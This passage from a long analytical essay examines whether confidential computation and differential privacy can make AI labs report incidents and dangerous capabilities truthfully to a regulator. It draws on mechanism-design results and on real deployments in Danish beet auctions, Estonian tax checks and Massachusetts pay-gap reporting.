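But the labs' results are probably correlated, because they train similar models by similar methods. If one model has learned to break into networks, others will probably learn to soon. Correlation alone doesn't change which functions are NCC, but Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that when it is combined with payments, parties can truthfully compute every yes-or-no function, including the reversible ones.

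The proof turns an entry into a bet on what the others will enter. Suppose lab B has crossed with probability 60 percent if lab A has, and 20 percent if lab A has not. If lab A enters yes, it receives 1 when lab B also enters yes and pays 1.5 when lab B enters no. If lab A enters no, no money changes hands. For a lab A that really has crossed, the bet is fair:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0

A bonus of 0.1 for entering yes makes it worth taking, but a lab A that has not crossed would lose 0.9 on average by taking it, even with the bonus.

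To set these payments, the payer has to know the 60 and the 20 percent, and there is little data from which to estimate them for a dangerous capability that appeared last year. If the true figure were 50 percent instead of 60, lab A would lose 0.15 on average by admitting that it had crossed, and would do better to enter no. The payer also has to know roughly what a right answer is worth to each lab, and must be able to collect from a lab that told the truth and lost its bet. Lab A can also tell from its own payment what lab B entered, so the scheme reveals some of what MPC was supposed to hide.

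Another difficulty is that the theorem shows only that truth-telling is one possible equilibrium. If lab A expects lab B to enter "no" whatever the facts, lab A loses 1.4 by entering "yes", so it will also enter "no". Labs that all want to look safe could easily settle on always entering "no".

Shoham and Tennenholtz also considered rewarding parties with accuracy instead of money. The centre occasionally gives a party a wrong answer, and how often depends on how well that party's entry fits with the others'. This doesn't help when the inputs are independent. When they are correlated, it can get parties to enter true data for reversible functions but not for dominated ones, because a lab that already knows the answer doesn't care how accurate the announcement is.

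### Sharing more than one bit

Companies that pool data usually want more than a yes-or-no answer. In a doctoral dissertation on data sharing, Nix imagines a search company and a social network that build a joint model from their private data. If either company can later remove and replace its own contribution to the model, it can use the same trick as with the sum. It enters fake data, then swaps in the real data after getting the result, so it has the only good model.

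In *Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis*, Kantarcioglu and Jiang (2013) develop theorems about incentives and use them to analyse several important data-analysis tasks that competitors could carry out so that entering true data is each party's best choice. As with majority and parity, the incentive to be truthful depends on the task, even before anyone chooses a protocol.

Nix uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a standard method that charges or rewards each party according to its effect on everyone else. The payments depend only on how good the result turns out to be, so nobody has to inspect the inputs, but someone must be able to judge the result. If the result is a predictive model, the companies can wait and see whether its predictions come true. A total of 16 incidents can't be checked this way, and an observer who could tell that it should have been 26 would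 not need the labs' reports.

*Sharing information with competitors* (Brânzei, Orlandi and Yang, 2018) drops the assumption that a party always cares most about getting the correct result itself. In its model, a party's utility is what it learns minus the most that any other party learns. Suppose lab A knows ten ways to trick AI models into ignoring their safety training, lab B knows four, and the lists do not overlap. If they pool everything, lab A learns four and lab B learns ten, so lab A's utility is −6 and it would rather not take part. If they swap four for four, each lab's utility is 0.

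The example shows that when parties are rewarded for information with other parties' information, those who contribute more have less left to learn. Brânzei and colleagues address this by giving different parties different results. For three parties who combine lists, they design a mechanism in which each party's best choice is to submit its full list, whatever the others do. They assume that parties can hide items but cannot invent them. This is reasonable for tricks that work on AI models, because the other labs can try them out.

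For larger groups, and for averages, Brânzei and colleagues' results are narrower because they apply only when each party must either submit its true data in full or stay out. The researchers justify this restriction by supposing that a trusted authority has signed the data, or that others can easily check it later and punish a liar. A lab whose true figure is 12 would then have to enter 12 or nothing, which is a very different choice from one where it could also enter 2.

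### Reasons to follow the steps

Even a lab that has entered its true count may not want to finish the protocol. The three labs end their sum by announcing their subtotals, 6, 45 and 75. Suppose they must all announce at the same moment. If labs B and C announce theirs, lab A learns the total whether or not it announces its own, and by withholding its subtotal it stops the other two from learning the total. If B or C withholds a subtotal, lab A can't learn the total either way. Lab A therefore never gains by announcing, and the same is true of B and C, so none of them announces a subtotal.

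Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, prove that this problem affects every protocol whose maximum length everyone knows, which included all the standard MPC protocols of the time. Nobody has a reason to send anything useful in the last round. Everyone can foresee that, so nobody has a reason to send anything useful in the round before it either, and so on back to the first round.

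Their remedy keeps the labs from knowing which round is the real one. In each attempt, every lab secretly tosses a coin that comes up heads, say, a quarter of the time. The labs then work out together whether the number of heads is odd, without showing their coins. If it is odd, each lab with heads must send its share of the answer. A lab with heads, call it lab A, then knows that the other two tossed either both heads or both tails. In the first case, all three are supposed to send, and lab A could withhold its share and be the only one to learn the answer. In the second case, only lab A is supposed to send. If it does, nobody has enough shares to learn the answer, and the labs try again with fresh shares. If it doesn't, the others notice and stop for good, and nobody learns the answer.

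With these coins, a lab that keeps quiet has a one in ten chance of being the only one to learn the answer and a nine in ten chance of ruining the computation for everyone. If a ruined computation is worth nothing to the lab, keeping quiet is worthwhile only if being the only one to know is worth more than ten times as much as everyone knowing. If that is too weak a deterrent, the labs can make the coins less likely to land heads, but the computation then takes longer. With coins that land heads a quarter of the time, it takes 320 rounds of messages on average, which is tolerable for a figure that a regulator needs every three months.

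Halpern and Teague use this method to replace the trusted centre for any NCC function when there are at least three parties. The function has to be NCC because they rely on Shoham and Tennenholtz's result to show that the parties will enter true inputs.

Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos, in *Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation*, allow for some parties that behave arbitrarily, even against their own interests. With seven labs, their protocol tolerates two such parties. They explicitly assume that the others have an incentive to take part and contribute their true inputs. They also need a stronger version of the NCC condition, under which a group with one more member than the number of arbitrary parties cannot work out the answer from its own inputs alone. Otherwise a lab could learn the answer with the arbitrary parties' help and skip the protocol.

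This work makes the semi-honest model easier to defend, since a self-interested lab may follow the protocol even if it is neither trusting nor trustworthy. Jiang, in *Incentive-driven and privacy-preserving collaborative computing*, considers semi-honest security insufficient for many kinds of data analysis and malicious security generally too inefficient, and instead proposes protocols that make it possible to hold a party liable if it breaches the others' privacy. But a lab that keeps every secret and enters 2 when the true figure is 12 would not be liable, because it has not breached anyone's privacy.

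### A lab that already knows its own result

All of these positive results assume that the parties want to learn the answer. That is plausible when labs compare themselves with one another. A lab might well want to know whether most of its competitors' models can also break into networks, and it can't find out if it falsifies its own entry. The assumption is much less plausible when a regulator asks a lab about its own model. The answer is then just the lab's own input, so the function is both dominated and reversible, and the lab still knows the true answer if it lies.

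If a regulator has secret test questions, a lab has slightly more reason to enter its real model, because it can't otherwise find out how the model would do on them. But the regulator sees the score too, and a lab that is nervous about the result can write its own test and run it in private.

Giving the total only to the regulator guards against labs that quit early, but it also removes the labs' reason to enter true data if, like the parties in Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, they tell the truth only to learn the answer. A regulator that relies on this motive has to let the labs see the total and accept whatever it reveals.

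Each lab wants the regulator to believe that its model is safe, whether or not it is. Lab A, whose model has not crossed the threshold, is happy for the regulator to know that, while lab C, whose model has crossed it, would like the regulator to be wrong. Exclusivity doesn't quite describe this motive, and neither do the other three motives in McGrew and colleagues' model. For lab C, though, the effect is the same as ranking exclusivity first, and no choice of question will make it truthful.

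The majority question has held up best so far, but it also fails under this motive. Suppose the regulator will impose burdensome restrictions on every lab if most have crossed. For a lab that has crossed, entering a false no can lower the chance of restrictions but cannot raise it. The lie leaves the lab unsure of the true answer, but the lab cares more about the restrictions. If every lab reasons this way, the result will be no, however many have crossed. A lab that has fallen behind might even enter a false yes if it expects the restrictions to hurt its rivals more. To give such labs a reason to enter the truth, the regulator has to attach consequences to the entries themselves, for example by auditing some of them and fining labs whose records do not match.

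## How leaks and penalties change the choice to report truthfully

A fine gives a lab a reason to enter its true count only if it outweighs the harm the lab would suffer from telling the truth. That harm includes whatever the regulator does in response to a bad count, and the risk that others learn the count. A correctly computed result can reveal it even without a hacker or a careless official.

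### What a correct total reveals

Suppose five labs add up their incidents for a quarter. Labs A to E enter 12, 5, 9, 4 and 11, and the total is 41. As in the three-lab examples, any four labs can pool their counts and subtract them from the total to get the fifth lab's count, so A to D can learn that E had 11. If only A, B and C pool theirs, they learn that D and E had 15 between them, so neither had more than 15. Even without collusion, if four labs have already published their counts, any reader can subtract them from the total to get the fifth.

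Repeated reports make it easier to work out a single lab's count. Suppose lab E joins the scheme late, and the regulator restates the previous quarter's total to include it, so the total rises from 30 to 41. Neither total alone reveals lab E's count, but the difference between them shows that it is 11, even if MPC computes both totals without a flaw.

### Blurring the total

The standard remedy is differential privacy, which limits how much one party's data can change the odds of any result. Let D and D′ be two sets of entries that differ in one lab's count. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

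Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. A rival that knows every other count, and starts out thinking lab E is equally likely to have had 0 or 100 incidents, can become at most 73 percent sure which number is right.

To achieve this for a total, the labs can add random noise inside the protocol, so that nobody can learn the noise and subtract it. The usual choice is Laplace noise, which is as likely to be positive as negative and whose average size is called its scale. The scale has to be the most that one participant can change the published figures, divided by ε. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2012) uses this rule in one of its designs. If the labs cap each count at 100, one lab can change the total by at most 100, so for ε = 1 the scale is 100.

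The noise is large for a total that is really 41 and can't exceed 500. The published figure would be off by 100 on average, and by more than 300 about one time in twenty. It would be negative a third of the time. If incidents doubled to 82 in the next quarter, the regulator would have little chance of noticing.

Lowering the cap to 20 reduces the scale to 20, which is still half the true total. It also counts a lab with 60 incidents as having 20, even though the regulator most needs to know about that lab. Whatever the cap, the average error as a share of the largest possible total is 1/(nε), where n is the number of participants. For ε = 1, this error is 20 percent with five labs and 0.2 percent with 500 hospitals.

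Repeated reports also weaken the protection, because their ε values add up. To keep to ε = 1 over a year of quarterly totals, the labs would have to use ε = 0.25 each quarter, with a noise scale of 400. Protection also weakens when several entries belong to the same lab. *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (Leung and Lui, 2012) proves, for a related definition of privacy, that the ε of a group grows in proportion to its size. If lab E enters separate counts for three models, each with ε = 1, the lab as a whole is protected only at ε = 3, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 20.

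### When privacy becomes a reason to lie

Noise also reduces how much a lab's entry can influence the regulator. If lab A enters 2 instead of 12, the total falls by 10, which is hard to detect under noise that averages 100 in size. The regulator is therefore nearly as likely to respond in any given way to either entry. McSherry and Talwar pointed out in 2007 that such a party can gain very little by lying. But Chen and colleagues note that it also has very little to gain from telling the truth, so it may lie just to protect its privacy.

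*Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?* (Xiao, 2012) describes a town that wants to build a hospital on a long road and asks residents where they live. The town builds at the median reported address, and everyone wants the hospital close to home. Nobody gains by lying, because a resident who lives east of the median can move it only by claiming to live west of it, which takes the hospital further away. Xiao adds a random number of imaginary residents at each point on the road before finding the median. This makes the procedure differentially private, and telling the truth remains a best choice because imaginary residents affect the median in the same way as real ones.

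Now suppose the town also publishes the blurred number of residents at each point. The blurring still meets the definition of differential privacy, and the hospital goes to the same place as before. Suppose also that everyone except one resident lives at the western end. That resident's answer has almost no chance of moving the median, and the most they can lose by giving a false address shrinks exponentially as the town grows. A truthful answer adds one to the count at their real address, and the amount this reveals depends on ε and doesn't shrink as the town grows. A resident who cares even slightly about privacy therefore does better to claim to live at the western end like everyone else.

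A regulator could make the same mistake with labs if it collected incident counts to set an inspection threshold at the industry's median, then published a blurred breakdown of how many labs fall into each range. A lab with an unusual count and little influence on the median would have a reason to report a typical count. Xiao mentions running the procedure as an MPC protocol as an alternative to trusting whoever collects the data, but this would not remove the lab's reason to misreport.

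The result depends on how one measures lost privacy. Xiao assumes that an answer unrelated to the truth involves no loss of privacy. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, criticise an early version of this measure with an example. Alice asks Bob whether he wants rye or wholewheat, and Bob would rather she didn't know his taste. If he is equally likely to prefer either, Alice can't tell his honest answer from a coin toss, so she draws the same conclusion from both. Yet the measure treats the honest answer as a complete loss of privacy and the coin toss as none.

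This objection should do little to reassure a regulator. If lab C enters 3 instead of 13 and its rivals believe it, they get a false but flattering impression of lab C, which it may prefer even to keeping its data private.

### Making the truth worth more than the secret

Parties that value privacy will still tell the truth if they have enough to gain from it. Nissim and colleagues illustrate this with a publisher that asks readers which of its magazines they like best and sends each reader a copy of the one they name. The publisher announces only the winner, which it picks at random with odds that favour the magazines with the most votes. A reader who names the wrong magazine loses g, the difference in value between their favourite and the copy they receive. If v is the price the reader puts on each unit of ε, the announcement costs them at most εv in privacy. They will therefore be truthful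 if

ε < g/v

For example, a reader with g = 2 and v = 10 will be truthful at ε = 0.1. If there are two magazines and one leads by 100 votes, the publisher will announce the wrong winner less than 1 percent of the time at that ε. If there are only five readers and they all prefer the same magazine, the publisher will announce the other one 44 percent of the time.

Some readers may value their privacy so highly that no useful ε would satisfy them. Nissim and colleagues set a ceiling on v and do not guarantee that readers above it will be truthful. In a large population, the publisher can use a small ε, which allows a ceiling high enough that only a negligible fraction of readers are above it. With five labs, giving up on one means losing a fifth of the data. Nissim and colleagues also find it plausible that people value privacy more when they have something to hide, in which case the missing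 lab may well be the worst one.

Chen and colleagues consider an election in which voters gain nothing from voting honestly except a chance to affect the result. The organisers add noise to the margin between two candidates and announce only the winner. For any given noise and set of other votes, one voter's choice either changes the winner or doesn't. If it doesn't, the announcement reveals the same amount either way, so the voter gains nothing by lying. If it does, an honest vote elects the candidate the voter prefers, which is worth more than the lost privacy when ε is small enough. Unlike the resident at the far end of the road, who had almost nothing at stake but a fixed amount of privacy to lose, a voter who is unlikely to affect the result is also unlikely to reveal anything by voting.

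How small ε must be depends on how much voters care about the result compared with their privacy, not on the number of voters. However many voters there are, the noise reduces the number who get the candidate they want by less than 1/ε on average, compared with the maximum possible. With ε = 0.1, that limit is ten votes, which is negligible among 10,000 voters but more than the total number of votes if the voters are five labs.

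Leung and Lui avoid adding noise and rely on the other participants' data to hide each entry. A rival that doesn't know the other counts cannot extract lab E's from the total, but four labs that pool their counts can. The method requires the entries to be independent and at least a fixed share of the participants to be truthful, though that share can be small. It also works best with many participants. In one example, residents state how much a new bridge would be worth to them, and small groups of them may collude. The bound on what a resident can gain by lying falls with the eighth root of the number of residents, so halving it takes 256 times as many people.

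Huang and Kannan (2012) prove in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* that payments make truthful and differentially private rules possible for a wider range of problems. Their motivating case, which resembles the position of AI labs, is oil companies bidding for oil fields after each has done expensive research into what the fields are worth. A company can bid truthfully and risk exposing that research, or blur its bid and accept a worse deal. Their rules protect the bids and make truthful bidding the best choice for companies that care about fields and money. However, Huang and Kannan don't count the value a company puts on secrecy among its motives, and Xiao's example shows that this omission can matter.

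Chen and colleagues admit two further weaknesses in their model that seem serious for labs. First, if everyone in a precinct is known to vote the same way, the winner's name reveals every vote, and the labs' results may be nearly as alike. Second, a small change in what others believe can have large consequences. A candidate who drops one place in a ranking can lose a job, and a lab could lose a large customer in the same way.

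The larger difficulty, which also limits the NCC results, is that participants in these models want the outcome that a truthful answer helps bring about, but a lab with 13 incidents does not want that outcome. The results might apply if the regulator asked labs which of two reporting formats they prefer. Confidential technical help with whatever weakness a lab reports is also roughly comparable to the free magazine, because a lab that names the wrong weakness gets useless help, though a lab could still say that it has no weaknesses.

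### Reading silence as bad news

If labs could keep quiet but not lie, confidentiality might matter less. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why customers should be suspicious of a seller who withholds information that could be checked. Suppose five labs have verified safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and customers know the scores but not which lab has which. If every lab keeps quiet, customers treat each as a 50, so the labs with 90 and 70 publish. The other three average 30, so the lab with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the lab with 30 publishes. Only the lab with 10 stays silent, and customers can infer its score.

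Managers may withhold news when disclosing it is costly. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose release lowers the present value of a firm's cash flows. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, a manager discloses news above a certain threshold and withholds news below it. Zhu (2015) attributes this result to the cost of disclosure in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a set of lecture slides on the model.

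Suppose that publishing a score also releases test details that help competitors, which hurts a lab as much as losing 25 points. The lab with 90 still publishes, since 65 is better than the average of 50. The remaining four labs average 40, so the lab with 70 also publishes, since 45 is better than 40. The last three average 30, and the lab with 50 would be left with 25 if it published, so it keeps quiet, as do the labs below it. Customers can no longer tell a mediocre lab from a dangerous one, because both can plausibly say they are keeping test details from competitors.

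If a confidential test reduced what a lab loses by publishing to 5 points, the lab with 50 would publish, then the lab with 30, and customers could again infer that the silent lab was the one with 10. This is a good argument for confidentiality, but only if customers can trust the published scores. Otherwise, the lab with 10 can publish a 90. Silence is also harder to interpret if a lab may not have run the test, which gives a lab that expects a bad score a reason not to run it.

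A joint total creates a similar problem, because a lab can avoid the suspicion that comes with refusing to take part by entering a false count, which looks the same as an honest one.

### Weighing the leak against the fine

A simple model shows how confidentiality can make labs more truthful or less. Let B be what the regulatory consequences of a truthful report would cost a lab. Let L be the harm from a leak and q the chance of one. Let F be the fine for a false report and p the chance that the regulator detects it. The truth then costs B + qL on average and a lie costs pF, so the truth is at least as good a choice when

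B + qL ≤ pF

The numbers below are purely illustrative, with B = 10, L = 100 and F = 200.

| Arrangement | q | p | Cost of truth | Cost of lying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator collects every lab's files | 0.2 | 0.1 | 30 | 20 | Lying |
| MPC replaces the files, detection stays the same | 0.01 | 0.1 | 11 | 20 | Truth |
| MPC replaces the files, detection gets worse | 0.01 | 0.05 | 11 | 10 | Lying |

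In the first row, the regulator might audit one of the five labs each quarter and uncover half of the lies it investigates, which gives p = 0.1. MPC then reduces the chance of a leak from 20 percent to 1 percent, which alone makes truthful reporting cheaper than lying. But MPC also withholds the labs' files, which may have helped the auditors, for example by describing an incident missing from a lab's count. If the regulator sees only a total and its auditors uncover a quarter of the lies, p falls to 0.05 and lying is cheaper again. Even if the protocol never leaked, the two choices would then cost the same. To make truthful reporting cheaper at q = 0.01, the regulator would have to raise the fine above 220.

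Leung and Lui prove a result of the same form for an organiser who checks m of n participants at random and fines each liar it catches d. Nobody gains by lying if (m/n) × d is at least as large as the most that a lie could otherwise gain. They assume that a check always exposes a lie, so with one check among five labs, the fine must be at least five times that gain. If up to three labs might act together, the fine must be three times that, because one lab might lie for the benefit of all three. They recommend such fines mainly where the gain from lying is already small, since otherwise the organiser may need more checks than it can afford or a fine too large to enforce.

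A lab with a dangerous model may gain a great deal by lying. In the example, the expected fine is 20 when p = 0.1. Reducing q from 0.2 to 0.01 raises the highest B at which a lab will tell the truth from 0 to 19. That would persuade many labs to report truthfully, but a lab with B = 50 will lie even if nothing leaks. The labs with the most dangerous models probably face the heaviest restrictions, so confidentiality is likely to have the least effect on the reports that matter most. The regulator could reduce B by promising leniency, as the European aviation rules do, but it may be collecting the data in order to restrict dangerous models.

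Another assumption in the model is that a false report contains nothing worth leaking. This is reasonable for a bare count, because a lab that reports 3 incidents instead of an embarrassing 13 never discloses the true number. It is less reasonable for a long file that describes the lab's systems accurately but omits ten incidents. Competitors would learn much the same from a leak of that file as from a leak of the honest one, so the lab's trade secrets would be at nearly the same risk whether it lied or not. Removing that risk would hardly change the lab's choice, because confidentiality encourages truthful reporting only to the extent that lying would have protected the secrets.

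The regulator might be able to keep detection at its old level without collecting every file. Suppose it uses MPC for the quarterly total but picks one lab in five at random and reads that lab's files in full. The chance of a leak is 0.2 for a lab that is picked and 0.01 for the others, or 0.048 on average, so reporting truthfully costs a lab 14.8. If the auditors still catch half of the lies they investigate, lying costs 20, so the lab does better to report truthfully. This works only if the auditors can find out what the lab entered and whether the files they are reading are complete.

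## Secure computation on confidential business data: deployments

Companies first entered confidential data into a large MPC system in 2008. In that deployment and later ones, any reason to trust the entries came from outside the cryptography, such as from market rules or another company's records.

### Danish farmers bid for beet contracts

Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beet for a single buyer, Danisco, under contracts that set how much each could deliver. When the European Union cut its support for beet growing, some farmers wanted to sell their contracts and others wanted to buy more, so the industry needed a national market for the contracts. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* describes the auction that Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues built for this purpose.

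Each farmer stated how many tons they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. An auctioneer had to add up supply and demand at each price and find where they met. Danisco and the growers' association, DKS, could not agree on an ordinary auctioneer. Danisco could not run the auction alone because bids show how productive a farm is and how well it is doing financially, and Danisco was renegotiating the contracts at the time. DKS could not run it alone either, because some contracts were collateral for farmers' debts to Danisco. A consultancy would have been expensive, and DKS and Danisco would still have had to agree on its security rules.

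Danisco, DKS and the research project behind the system each ran a server. Farmers' computers split the bids into encrypted shares, so no single server could read them. On 14 January 2008, three laptops computed the price from the bids of 1,229 farmers. According to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, the computation took about thirty minutes, and farmers traded about 25,000 tons of production rights.

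The protocol assumed semi-honest servers. None of the three hosts seriously expected the others to attack the system, but none wanted responsibility for storing the bids. Bogetoft and colleagues describe semi-honest security as a way to "choose not to know" sensitive data. This supports the assumption better than general goodwill would, because each host had its own reason to avoid knowing the bids.

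Nobody checked whether the farmers' bids were honest, but farmers had little to gain by lying. If the price is 200 kroner a ton, a farmer who values a ton of rights at 250 but bids as if it were worth 180 misses a gain of 50. A farmer who values it at 150 but bids as if it were worth 220 loses 50. A very large bidder might gain a little by moving the price, but that is hard in a market with more than a thousand others. Bogetoft and colleagues also left out protection against bidders who tamper with the software, because bidders had a clear interest in a working auction.

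Secrecy may have made the bids more accurate. Bogetoft and colleagues argue that fear alone of Danisco misusing the bids could have changed how farmers bid. In a survey after the bidding, 78 percent of the farmers who answered agreed that the confidentiality of their bids was important. But the survey reached only farmers who had taken part, and there was no similar auction without MPC for comparison, so the survey cannot show how many farmers would have stayed away or bid differently without that confidentiality.

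### Two declarations of the same sale

In Estonia, companies did have something to gain from false data. A company owes value-added tax (VAT) on its sales and can deduct the VAT it has paid on its purchases. In 2013 the Estonian tax board estimated that the country was losing more than 220 million euros of VAT a year, and one of the main methods of evasion was not declaring sales. Parliament passed a law that required companies to list their invoices with every partner they did more than 1,000 euros of business with in a month.

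Companies objected to the law, and their traders' association warned that a tax officer could copy the data and use it later in a business career. In December 2013 the president vetoed the law, partly because it would create "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

Cybernetica, an Estonian company that makes MPC software, then built a prototype to find suspicious companies without opening anyone's invoices. *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System* (Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues) proposed three hosts for the servers, all assumed to be semi-honest: the tax board, the traders' association and a government agency that runs official registers. Each company would send secret shares of its invoices to the three servers, which would give the tax board a risk score for every company. The board could then demand the full records of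 the risky ones.

The main test compared what buyers and sellers had declared. In an example from Cybernetica's *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies*, company A declares 10,000 euros of sales, but company B declares 20,000 euros of purchases from A. If VAT is 20 percent, A saves 2,000 euros if the sale was really 20,000 euros, and B gains 2,000 euros if it was really 10,000. Either way, an honest declaration from the other company exposes the lie. A protocol cannot verify an input without outside evidence, which here comes from the trading partner.

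Matching declarations cannot expose fraud when both companies report the same false invoice. A shell company can issue the invoice, declare the sale, and vanish before paying the tax, while the buyer claims the deduction. The prototype also flagged companies whose listed invoices made up too small a share of the total sales on their main VAT form, and marked the partners of risky companies as potentially risky.

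Developers built the prototype in three and a half person-months. Bogdanov and colleagues estimated that it would need ten days and about 20,000 euros' worth of hardware to process one month of data (50 million transactions from 80,000 companies). The tax board found this slow because it was used to processing VAT returns in three days. Later versions ran much faster on rented computers. Siim reports in *Sharemind*, a set of slides from Cybernetica, that processing 100 million transactions took less than three hours and cost $126 when all the servers were in one region. With servers in two European regions, it took about five hours and cost $223. But all the servers belonged to one cloud company, and Siim notes that a real system should use three companies. The fast version also relied on nobody being able to identify a company from its number of business partners.

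The tax board also objected to revealing its fraud tests, which it normally keeps secret, and faster computation would not have solved this. Each host has to know which program it is running, so the board would have had to share the tests with the traders' association, whose members it wanted to test. The association was also an awkward choice for a semi-honest host, because it had good reason to protect its members' invoices but less reason to ensure that their risk scores were correct. Bogdanov and colleagues suggested technical audits of the computation to address this.

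In the end the tax board did not use MPC for the invoices. The president accepted a revised law that gave companies more time to prepare, and the board went ahead with an unencrypted system for late 2014, which Cybernetica won the contract to build. Estonia therefore uses ordinary risk-analysis software to compare buyers' and sellers' declarations, which companies are legally required to supply.

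The tax board did use MPC in 2015, for a study of whether working while at university was related to failing to graduate on time. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how the study linked the board's tax records with the education ministry's student records. Siim reports over 10 million tax records and 600,000 study records, and lists two government IT bodies and Cybernetica as the hosts. Data protection and tax secrecy rules had been obstacles to combining the records. Both sets already existed for other purposes, so nobody had a reason to falsify them for the study.

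### From a pledge to a legal duty in Massachusetts

In 2013 the city of Boston wanted to measure the gender pay gap across local employers. Many companies pledged to contribute payroll data through the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the mayor's office, but the effort stalled. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) found that companies feared legal and commercial trouble if their data leaked. The outsiders who might have held the data also feared lawsuits. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *DE-ID 201 Webinar Meeting Notes* (2018), the developers from Boston University recalled that the third party's lawyers would not accept the liability.

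The university offered MPC instead. Each employer disguised its pay totals with large random numbers, then sent the disguised totals to one party and the random numbers to another. The university and the council could have uncovered an employer's data by working together. Himmelsbach and colleagues report that the developers still chose a semi-honest protocol because business leaders could understand it, and relied on the risk to both organisations' reputations to deter collusion. Running the system cost little. Most of the expense was staff time, and developing the system and persuading companies to use it took two years.

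Participation rose at first, from 69 employers with about 113,000 employees (11 percent of the local workforce) in the 2016 report to 114 employers with 16 percent of the workforce in the 2017 report. The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* reports 134 companies for 2021, but slightly fewer employees than in 2017. More than 200 companies had signed the pledge by early 2018, which means that many companies stayed out after promising to take part, even though MPC would have hidden their data.

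Mistakes were a serious worry because a single wrong value, such as 90 million dollars instead of 9 million, can spoil the total. Nobody can find the error later by looking through the entries. The developers therefore put checks on the employer's side so that the software could warn users about suspicious values before sending them, though these checks catch only slips, not plausible false figures. Employers could also correct and resubmit their spreadsheets during a session, which usually lasted two weeks.

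Employers had little reason to enter false pay data, since only the combined results became public. They also received a private ranking against the other employers, which false data would have made less useful. Nobody has shown that the entries were accurate, though. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows, Research from BU and City Finds* (2026) reports that the gap fell from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. Pay may well have become more equal, but the reported gap could also have narrowed because different employers took part or because they filled in the spreadsheet differently.

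This work began with a voluntary pledge, but a 2024 state law now requires employers with at least 100 workers in Massachusetts to file data every year on the sex, race and job category of their staff. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* describes companies masking their pay totals before sending them to the platform, as in Boston. But according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *Workforce Data Reporting FAQs*, employers upload a PDF or image of the form they have already sent to the federal government. Private employers' forms contain no pay data, because the federal government no longer asks for it.

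According to the state office's *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2025), researchers kept the files on computers that were never connected to the internet, extracted the numbers with text-recognition software, and only then used MPC for the analysis. They also added noise to the results. So MPC protects the data during the analysis, but the state and the researchers can read the forms they receive. The law keeps individual forms out of the public record.

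Because the forms were readable, the researchers could throw out duplicates, compare each table with its row and column sums, and correct large discrepancies by hand. The *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) estimates on this basis that the data it used from private employers was about 98 percent accurate. That figure measures how accurately the software copied the forms, not whether the forms were true. The best reason to believe them is that employers must file the same form with the federal government, so a false copy for the state would not match the federal one, although an employer could still send the same false form to both.

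The legal duty did not get every employer to report. In 2025 the state received 3,014 forms from private employers, covering about 40 percent of the private workforce. In 2026 it received 2,294 submissions. The researchers could use 1,526 of these, which covered about 37 percent of the workforce at employers the federal form is meant for. They warn against comparing the two years because they did not track whether the same organisations reported. At a 40 percent response rate, a regulator of five AI labs would receive data from two of them.

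### Proposals for banks and statistical offices

Bank supervision is a closer parallel to AI safety than beet auctions or payroll studies, because regulators can restrict a bank based on its true figures. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) proposed in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* that banks use MPC to add up their risky positions without revealing them to one another or to a regulator. They demonstrated the idea with 24 years of public data on the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. Their protocols assume that banks follow the steps and do not collude.

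Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol does not ensure that banks enter truthful data, and they would keep the usual examinations and penalties. But they also argue that privacy gives banks a strong incentive to be truthful. They think a bank's main reason to obscure its position is to protect proprietary information, so once that information is safe, lying brings no discernible benefit and could ruin the bank's reputation.

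As with the labs, this argument applies only to a bank that wants to protect a trade secret. A bank that has lent far too much against property, and expects a high total to lead to stricter rules, benefits from a low total even if its own figure stays secret.

Two years later, Flood and colleagues proposed three uses of cryptographic and statistical privacy tools. One was a public index of financial stress that would draw on confidential data. Another was to give researchers access to loan records without exposing borrowers. The third was to let supervisors in different countries compute market concentration without sharing the underlying data. The third use seems the most promising for ensuring true inputs, because national supervisors would enter data about banks whose books they can already inspect, so the computation would not rely on unverified claims from the banks.

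They also note that large banks have "no crowd big enough to hide in". Noise that conceals whether a huge bank took part would make most market statistics useless. They suggest hiding only changes up to a certain amount, perhaps the size of the hundredth-largest bank. A similar rule for AI labs could make it hard for rivals to tell whether a lab had 11 incidents or 14, but would not hide the difference between 11 and 60. The Massachusetts data has the same limit. Its noise usually changes each published count of private-sector workers by no more than 45, which is enough to mask one person but not an employer with 2,500 staff.

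Abbe and colleagues expected the financial industry to adopt their method quickly and perhaps voluntarily. More than a decade later, there is no well-documented case of a bank supervisor using either paper's proposals for routine reporting. Statistical offices have gone further. In March 2026, Cybernetica completed a project for Eurostat, the EU's statistical authority, to design a shared system that would let public bodies and companies compute joint statistics without exchanging their data. The design combines MPC with secure enclaves, protected parts of a chip that the machine's operator cannot read. So far the project has produced detailed specifications and a small prototype, and a working system is left to future projects.

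### Did secrecy bring more data, or truer data?

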